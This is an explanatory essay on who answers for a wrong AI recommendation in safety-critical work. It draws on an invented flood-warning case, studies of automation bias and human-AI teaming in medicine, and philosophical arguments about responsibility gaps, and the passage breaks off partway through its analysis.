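# Who answers for a wrong AI recommendation: audit records, responsibility and trust in safety-critical work

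## What does it mean to audit an AI recommendation and to assign responsibility for it?

An AI recommendation is an output that proposes an action or judgement which a person may accept, change or reject. Radiologists receive recommendations about scans, air traffic controllers about routes, and emergency staff about warnings and evacuations. Auditing a recommendation means reconstructing what the system proposed, what data it used and what people did with the proposal, then checking all of this against a standard. Assigning responsibility means deciding who must answer for the recommendation if it turns out to be wrong. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a disaster-warning pilot in which municipal staff wanted to know who is responsible if an AI recommendation is wrong.

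The question is most pressing in safety-critical work. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, call a system safety-critical when its failure can, under certain conditions, harm people or the environment. Their examples include medical devices, cars, aircraft, nuclear power plants and defence systems. The makers and operators of such a system typically write a safety case, a documented argument that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. This argument is harder to make for machine learning, because engineers agree much less about good practice. The people who receive an AI recommendation may also be short of time. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, describe control centres where teams supervise complex, changing processes under time pressure and have to find a remedy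 when something goes wrong.

### Recommendation, automated action, teammate

An AI recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an automated action needs no one to carry it out. A flood model, for example, produces a line of text on a screen, while a driverless car brakes by itself. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) uses a common shorthand for the person's role, in which she is "in the loop" if she approves decisions and "on the loop" if she supervises and can intervene.

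In practice, the line between a recommendation and an automated decision can be thinner than it looks. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person to be an effective check on a system: power to change the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. The paper rules out "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference. A "reject" button is a pseudo-option if everyone downstream ignores it. An officer with such a button receives recommendations in name only, and her organisation is in effect running an automated system while she watches.

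Much of the research on people who work with AI advice is called human-AI teaming. Unlike a tool and its user, the members of a team are supposed to depend on each other's work, have roles, and stay together for more than one interaction. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, find the usual definitions too loose to tell a teammate from a tool. They sorted 54 experimental studies by how the members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated. In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI system advised one person, who alone made the final decision. Another 11 studies had three or more members in different roles, working at the same time and sharing the lead. Because the literature calls all of these teams, a reader has to check a study's set-up before applying its result elsewhere. For example, how a pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator share leadership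 on a reconnaissance flight is weak evidence about an officer who reads one output and decides.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reviews a dispute over whether AI systems should be called "teammates" at all. Klein and colleagues had set three conditions for machines that share work with people: a person can see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. Whether meeting these conditions makes a system a teammate remains contested, and critics object that the language of collaboration can give machines credit that belongs to people. Presumably it can also misplace blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an AI system can cause harm but cannot answer for it, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. A human-AI team can be defined more modestly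 as one or more people and an AI system that share a task and depend on each other's work. This definition avoids the problem because it does not imply that the system can be blamed.

### A flood, and the parties who might answer for it

In an invented case, a city uses an AI flood model that combines river gauge readings, rainfall forecasts and a terrain map, and gives the night duty officer a recommendation for each district. At 02:10, in heavy rain, the screen for a low-lying riverside district shows "do not evacuate", with an estimated 6% chance of flooding. The officer accepts the recommendation at 02:14 and turns to the next district. By 05:30 the streets are under water, and several residents who would have had time to leave are in hospital.

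Investigators find that an upstream gauge froze at 23:40 and kept sending the same river level. The model had no check for this and processed the old value as current. They also find that a fire crew radioed in a report of water on a road in the district at 02:05.

Five parties could have to answer for the outcome. Each had a different view of the problem and different means of preventing it.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
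|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, which runs the gauges | That one gauge had sent an identical reading for two and a half hours of heavy rain | Flag the reading as suspect or withdraw it |
| Developer, which built the model (the "provider" in EU law) | That the model had no check for frozen inputs | Add the check, or warn customers that it was missing |
| Deploying organisation, the city's emergency agency (the "deployer" in EU law) | That it had never tried the model with a failed gauge, and that one officer covered the whole city at night | Run the test, add staff, pay for a second source of river levels |
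| Duty officer, the operator | What the screen showed, and what the fire crew had said | Reject the recommendation, send someone to look at the river, wake the supervisor |
| Supervisor, on call at home | That the procedure required a call before an evacuation, and no call before a decision to stay | Require a call in both cases |

Real lists can be longer, such as the one in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which includes regulators and separates the developers of a system from the providers of the model inside it. Political and legal writers call the resulting difficulty the "problem of many hands", a term that Ryan and colleagues trace to Thompson. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for it.

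Asking who caused the harm does little to shorten the list. Porter and colleagues propose a test from legal theory: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Here the rain, the frozen gauge, the model without a check, the officer's agreement and the call that nobody made together suffice for residents to be at home when the water arrives. The frozen gauge is necessary because the other conditions would not have sufficed without it, and so is the officer's agreement. The missing call is necessary too, provided that the supervisor would have ordered people out. A party need only be *a* cause to meet this test, so all five may well qualify. A party must meet some further condition before it deserves criticism or owes anybody money.

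### Accountability, moral responsibility, blame and liability

In ordinary speech, "responsible" can mean several of these other things at once. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four senses: being a cause, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, adds a fifth, the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. Four terms matter most for the flood.

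Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It comes with a position and does not presuppose fault. The head of the emergency agency may have to explain the night's events to the city council even if she was on holiday, and the council may fully accept her explanation.

Moral responsibility means being a fit target of praise or blame. Porter and colleagues consider a person morally responsible for an outcome if she was a cause of it, could practically have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. They call this last stage "moral accountability", a narrower sense of accountability than the duty to explain. The duty officer could have rejected the recommendation. Whether she could have foreseen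 the flood depends a good deal on whether she heard the radio message. If she did, she had a reason to doubt the screen, but she may not have heard it if three other calls came in during the same minute.

Blame is something people do, such as resenting or accusing someone, demanding an apology, or punishing them. People can blame someone who does not deserve it, and the person nearest to the event is easy to blame. Porter and colleagues warn that the operator can become a "liability sink", who bears the legal consequences of faults that others built into the system.

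Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. In the common-law tort of negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Under other rules, a party can be liable without being at fault, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act.

After the flood, the head of the agency may have to account for the decision, the developer's engineers may deserve moral criticism because they knew about frozen gauges and kept quiet, the newspapers may blame the officer, and the city may pay the compensation. But if the engineers could not have predicted the error and the officer could not have spotted it, somebody should be responsible for the harm, yet no one seems to meet the conditions. Philosophers call this supposed situation a responsibility gap. Organisations try to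 prevent it through assignable responsibility, an arrangement under which anyone can name the person or body that answers for each decision.

### Auditability, explainability and transparency

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation, usually of whether something complies with a standard. Auditability is the capacity of a system, including the processes around it, to undergo an audit. The definition covers the whole life of a system, from the training data to maintenance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on individual decisions. Under its definition, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what a system decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. This definition is meant for AI agents,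 which carry out long chains of actions. A recommendation involves a short chain, from the data to the output to the person's response, and an independent person should be able to retrace all of it.

An audit usually relies on a recommendation log, which stores data about each recommendation, such as the time, the model version, the inputs, the output and what the operator did. Each record includes the output's provenance, meaning the data, sources and processing steps it came from. The log matters more in the flood than it would have in an evacuation, because sirens, buses and phone calls leave traces, while a decision to do nothing may leave none unless somebody records it.

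Verma and colleagues note that people often confuse auditability with transparency and explainability. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and use. Explainability concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its results. Theis and colleagues quote the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of explainability, which refers to "understandable and relevant information" on how an application comes to its results.

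In the flood case, transparency, explainability and auditability are easy to tell apart. Suppose the developer has published the model's design and training data. The system is then transparent, but that doesn't help an auditor find out what was on the screen at 02:10 if the city saved nothing. Or suppose the screen explained its 6% figure by a steady river level upstream. That explanation is faithful to the model, even though the river wasn't steady, but no auditor can examine it if it vanished when the officer moved to the next district. Now suppose the model is a black box, but the city kept a log with the gauge reading in every entry. An investigator who doesn't know how the model works can see the same reading repeated from 23:40 onwards and find the fault within minutes. Verma and colleagues accept that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable, though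 both properties make an audit easier.

A log of this kind is still not enough to determine who should answer for the flood. It can show that the officer agreed four minutes after the recommendation appeared. Whether four minutes was careless depends on what her job required, what the agency had taught her about the model and how many districts she had to cover. Somebody has to judge these things by a standard that is not in the log. Safety investigators are wary of moving from what happened to who is responsible. In guidance cited by Porter and colleagues, NHS England tells investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers associate it with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues argue that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so an investigator can trace causes without accusing anyone.

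Assigning responsibility also depends on being able to audit the recommendation. Suppose the agency has a rule that the duty officer answers for evacuation decisions. Nobody can apply it fairly without knowing whether the screen showed 6% or 60%, whether a warning accompanied the figure, and whether the system would have let her override it. These facts determine whether the conditions of control and knowledge were met. Even a good log will miss some relevant facts. For example, a log of the model's inputs and outputs would not contain the fire crew's message, which went out over the radio.

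### Trust and reliance

Keeping a record may also affect how staff treat the system, and here two words need separating. Trust is an attitude. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, takes over a widely used definition by Lee and See: the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, actually following the recommendation. (Patton calls the behaviour "dependence" and keeps "reliance" for agreeing with a system that raises no alarm; the broader sense is now common in research on AI advice.)

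Suppose the duty officer rates her trust in the flood model at 2 out of 5 on a questionnaire, yet over the year she has followed 190 of its 200 recommendations, or 95%. The two are consistent, because at two in the morning she has no second forecast and nobody to ask. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) did much the same with AI systems. One called AI terrible at mathematics, and the study also records the remark "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

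The gap between trust and dependence also appears among people who have alternatives. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. A survey showing that staff trust a system more is therefore poor evidence that they use it differently.

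The 95% also doesn't show whether the officer uses the model well. She rejected 10 of the 200 recommendations. If 10 were wrong and those were the ones she rejected, she made the right decision every time. If she rejected 10 correct ones instead, she followed every wrong recommendation of the year and overruled the model only when it was right. Her trust score and rate of agreement are the same in both cases. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" only for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Measuring it requires comparing each recommendation, and each response, with what turned out to be true. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people following automated advice instead of doing their own checking, including when the advice is wrong.

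## How well do people catch wrong AI recommendations?

Anyone who holds the duty officer responsible for accepting a wrong recommendation assumes that a competent person in her position could have noticed the error. Experimenters can test this assumption because they know which recommendations are wrong and can see how people respond to them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No real AI system produced the suggestions, and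 a product that made 12 errors in 40 cases would probably not reach a clinic. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence radiologists than of how often this happens at work.

### Nurses and physicians with faulty advice

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, deliberately varied the AI's performance across cases, from good to mediocre to badly wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes their study of 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant worked through ten historical patient cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings for the others. Participants always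 saw vital signs, lab results and demographic data. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's percentage prediction of an emergency, annotations that marked relevant data, both, or neither.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of their study, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The university's release gives slightly different figures, a gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%. The loss can exceed 100% because the baseline is how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose a nurse working alone rates emergencies 3 points higher on average than patients who are in no danger. A 100% loss closes that gap, and a 120% loss means that she rates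 the emergencies 0.6 points lower.

The algorithm performed poorly on some routine cases that nurses without AI handled easily, and its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those same cases. An expert witness who later reviews an operator's decision using only the raw data, and finds the answer obvious, has done a different task, because the operator also saw the AI's prediction. Most of the participants were students. Practising nurses might resist misleading predictions better, although the researchers write that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI mistake.

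Physicians trained to criticise AI output are also vulnerable to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a randomised trial in Pakistan, whose protocol Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out in *Trust or Verify?*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model, alongside ordinary reference sources. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with errors. After statistical adjustment, the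 difference was 14 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

These averages probably understate the damage from faulty advice. Three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so if both groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the other three was about twice as large as the average loss. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, however, so it can show that faulty advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

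In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then again after seeing the answer of a language-model system that cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When physicians were wrong and the system was right, they took its advice 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, which means they abandoned about a third of the correct answers they had already written down.

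People who agree with a wrong recommendation may have been wrong without it too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without AI was also wrong. In the other 12, the diagnosis changed from correct without AI to incorrect with it. If a recommendation log stored only the AI's output and the final decision, a reviewer would see 93 acceptances of wrong advice and could not identify those 12.

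### Why errors get through

Automation bias can cause errors of omission, where a person takes no action because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where she follows the system despite evidence against it. The duty officer made an error of omission if she never looked for other signs of flooding because the screen showed "do not evacuate". She made an error of commission if she heard the fire crew's report of water on the road and still went with the screen. The Ohio State nurses mostly had the evidence in view, but the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed the annotations next to it. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient in the first place. They doubt that participants were lazy or had deliberately handed the decision over. If so, telling staff to stay alert is unlikely to help much.

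Loss of situation awareness starts before any recommendation appears. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what will probably happen next. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, explain the loss with a standard four-step model of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act). A recommender system takes over the first two steps and often proposes an answer to the third. The person who must approve the answer has skipped the steps in which she would have learned enough to doubt it. Theis and colleagues describe something similar in control rooms, where supervising an automatic process takes the operator out of the inner control loop, sometimes for long periods. The officer with the flood model had no plot of river levels to look at, whereas an officer who drew one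 by hand might well have wondered why the line was flat in heavy rain.

Time pressure should make both problems worse, because a hurried person can skip checking without anything visibly going wrong. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify, and a deadline makes any check harder to finish. Direct evidence is thinner. Qazi and colleagues gave both groups the same 75 minutes, and Srivastava and colleagues set no time limit, so neither experiment can isolate the effect of haste. It is reasonable to guess that having four minutes at night made the officer more likely to accept the recommendation, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much more likely.

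People also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model barely improved diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians may have lacked practice in questioning the model. Other people may dislike automation, or have learned from a run of false alarms that warnings are usually false. Such under-reliance gets less attention than automation bias, but it can do as much harm if someone rejects a correct recommendation to evacuate.

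### Is the pair better than its better member?

Finding out whether the errors outweigh the benefits requires comparing the pair with each member working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks that involved choosing between set options, as the duty officer does, that second figure was −0.27.

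Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person led to worse results than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
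|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. A further reason is that a reviewer can reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones. The duty officer received 200 recommendations in a year, of which 10 were wrong. If she rejects 5 of those 10 and 6 of the 190 correct ones, the city makes 189 right decisions, one fewer than if it had followed the model every time. If a system is wrong at a rate *e*, and a reviewer rejects a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *r* of its correct ones, she improves on the system only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*. When she catches half of the errors, *r* has to stay below about 2.6% if *e* is 5%, and below about 0.5% if *e* is 1%, so the limit on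 mistaken rejections gets stricter as the system improves.

This calculation gives every error equal weight, but a city would not. It may be worth evacuating people needlessly six times to have them out of their homes for five floods. An average score can't show whether it is, and most of the pooled experiments report no other measure that could.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature, select 420 papers and extract the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so individual numbers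 may be wrong. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and found the same pattern, which suggests that better models have not removed the problem.

### A screening programme that did better with AI

In Swedish breast screening, by contrast, AI support improved detection. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, or 338 of 420 cancers and 262 of 355, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support did not increase the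 rate of false alarms.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is enough to conclude that AI-supported screening is no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

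These results contradict the experiments with faulty advice less directly than they seem to, because Gommers and colleagues compared two ways of running a programme and did not test whether radiologists noticed when the AI was wrong. A programme can find more cancers overall even if its radiologists overlook most of the cancers that the AI misses. Some of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group may have been missed by both.

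The set-up also differed in ways that probably helped. The Swedish system gave each mammogram a risk score, sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. This directed human attention to the images where a second look was most useful. *AutoAnalysis* likewise found better results where people and AI had separate sub-tasks, though this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes. The radiologists, who were moderately to highly experienced, also had the whole image, so a tumour the AI failed to mark was still visible to them. Someone shown a figure of 6% cannot tell from it that a gauge has frozen. A system fit for a national programme also presumably errs far less often than the one in the Pakistani trial, where half of the flawed set was deliberately wrong.

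Nobody can tell from the Swedish trial which of these features mattered, because the AI group had all of them at once. Other screening studies narrow it down a little. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes a Korean study in which single radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, so sorting women between one and two readers can't be the whole explanation. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists could not see the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a case went to a consensus meeting if the AI's risk score was high enough, even when no radiologist had flagged it. A radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's result can't defer to it, so her opinion is independent evidence about whether the AI is right.

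### Explanations and reviewing order

The usual proposal for helping people catch errors is to have the system explain its recommendations. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for research on explainability, situation awareness, trust, bias, training and ways to measure a team's performance. Research since then suggests that explanations help people accept good advice more than they help them reject bad advice.

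In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three forms: an answer alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, and the other two formats made no significant difference.

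Part of that gain may come from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave the bare answer. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for correctness, but it was no longer significant among cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong. That restriction also removes many of the cases in which advice could make a difference. Cases in which both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong tell us more about error detection. Radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of these cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the bare answer. They followed it in 80% with the ranked list, perhaps because the list resembles the way physicians lay out their own thinking.

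Citations can mislead in the same way. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought a cited source supported a wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they kept it in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and physicians who already find an answer convincing may be more likely to think its sources support it. Physicians were also much more willing to adopt correct advice when they thought a source supported it, so removing the citations would make them less likely to accept correct advice too.

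Another approach is to show people how likely a recommendation is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which three of six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial doesn't separate the effects of the two cues, and a traffic light can mislead when the models behind it share a source of error. For example, if the duty officer had seen a traffic light based on three more flood models that used the same frozen gauge, it would have been green.

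Another approach is to have people form their own view before they see the recommendation. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US clinicians to consult an AI system either first or after writing down their own assessment. The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better than the AI-second group. But the AI alone scored about as well as either group, so deferring to it did little harm to scores, and the researchers planted no errors for clinicians to catch. They also saw signs that the clinician's answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent second opinion.

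Srivastava and colleagues tested what happens when the AI fails. Their online volunteers decided whether a probe should land on Mars, with a simulated AI that was right every time in one phase and 60% of the time in the other. Some saw the satellite positions, weather and entry angle before the proposed trajectory, while others went straight to the trajectory. Those who saw the context first made better judgements and were better at recognising when the AI was likely to fail. A flood screen could easily do the same by showing the raw gauge curve and recent radio reports before the recommendation. It could also ask for the officer's own estimate, which would give a later auditor the information missing from the 93 pathology acceptances.

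### When a human reviewer is a safeguard

Organisations often present the person who makes the final decision as protection against AI errors, and sometimes that person does catch them. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model made up) in 6.5% of a language model's responses. The cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations when overseeing the model, and their assessments with it contained fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations concerned details that a cardiologist could check against the file, such as the patient's sex or a feature that the scan report did not mention. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial, in which researchers could not tell the notes of physicians with AI support from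 those of physicians without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that physicians catch errors, since the notes may be similar just because the AI was rarely wrong.

The evidence supports relying on a reviewer when she could do the task well without the AI, has information that did not come through the AI, and has time to compare that information with the AI's recommendation. Preferably, she should form her own judgement before seeing the recommendation. If the AI is clearly better at the task than she is, her review may still be useful for catching rare, serious errors, but the organisation would have to show that she catches those errors in particular. Neither an overall accuracy figure nor a rule that a human must approve every output shows this.

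The duty officer was poorly placed to catch the wrong recommendation, because the fire crew's message was the only independent evidence available. In Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), Morey and Rayo propose that organisations test people and AI together, on cases the AI handles well and cases it handles badly. The city could have done this in an afternoon by freezing a gauge in a simulation and asking its duty officers to respond to the AI's recommendation. If nine out of ten had accepted it, it would be hard to argue that the city had a right to expect the officer on duty that night to reject it.

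## Who is morally responsible when the recommendation is wrong?

If nine out of ten duty officers would have accepted "do not evacuate", it is hard to blame the officer on duty that night, but it doesn't follow that anyone else is more to blame. Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, knowledge and control. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) says that a person must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives.

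### Control and knowledge on the night

The data supplier controlled the gauge and had evidence of a fault in its database, but perhaps nobody was looking at it. If so, the staff on shift didn't know about the fault, and the question is who decided to leave the gauges unwatched at night.

The developer had no control over the decision at 02:14, but it did have control earlier, when its engineers could have added a check for frozen inputs. If they knew that gauges freeze, they meet both conditions for being responsible for leaving the check out. If they didn't think of that risk, they may still be responsible for the oversight, because sensors fail often enough that anyone building a flood model should consider it.

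The agency chose the model, the staffing and the procedure. It didn't know the check was missing, but it knew it had never run the test that would have revealed this, so its ignorance is a weak excuse.

The officer had the most direct control, but she knew little unless she heard the fire crew's message. The supervisor was at home, knew nothing about the decision and could not affect it. He is responsible only if he wrote the procedure that left him out, or saw that it was lopsided and did not change it.

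So control and knowledge both existed, but the same person seldom had both at the same time. Whether anyone is responsible depends largely on how far a person who made an earlier choice, such as leaving out a check, is responsible for harm that occurs much later.

### The case for a responsibility gap

Matthias argues that people hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

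The rule fails for learning machines because no manual can list what a machine will do after it has changed itself. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had altered its own parameters after installation. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so a better programmer could not have prevented them all. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such errors to be justly held responsible for them, and that society cannot realistically give the machines up.

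He thinks human review does not solve the problem. His example is a system that finds lung cancer cells in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist. He argues that requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, and that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. That last claim is too broad, because Swedish radiologists were given AI support to help them find more cancers with less reading. But it fits the duty officer's case fairly well if the city bought the flood model so that it could manage without a hydrologist on the night shift.

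Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a stricter conclusion about war. He argues that armed forces should not deploy autonomous weapons that choose their own targets, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have disclosed that it could choose wrong targets, and they cannot control what it learns. The commanding officer resembles a gunner who accepts that some shells will land off target, but the comparison weakens as the weapon makes more of its own choices. The machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer punishment.

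An AI recommendation is very different from this aircraft, and Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each strike would avoid the dilemma for some time. But he adds that a version of it returns when the person making the final decision relies on other decisions made by an AI. His example is a fighter pilot whose display has already sorted radar signals into friends and enemies. If the display is wrong, it is doubtful that the pilot is responsible for shooting. The duty officer is in the same position with her 6% figure.

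Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command makes it possible to determine who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. A city agency can likewise use its hierarchy to identify who must answer for the flood. But that person's position doesn't establish whether they had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame.

### From "nobody could predict it" to "nobody is responsible"

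Applied to the flood, the argument from unpredictability has four steps:

1. Nobody could predict that the model would show "do not evacuate" for this district at 02:10.
2. A person is responsible for an output only if she could have predicted it.
3. So nobody is responsible for the output.
4. The output led to the harm, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

Step 1 is true of the particular event, because nobody knew which gauge would freeze or when. But anyone who knew how the model used its inputs could have predicted that a frozen gauge on a rising river would make the estimate too low, so Step 1 is false of this kind of event.

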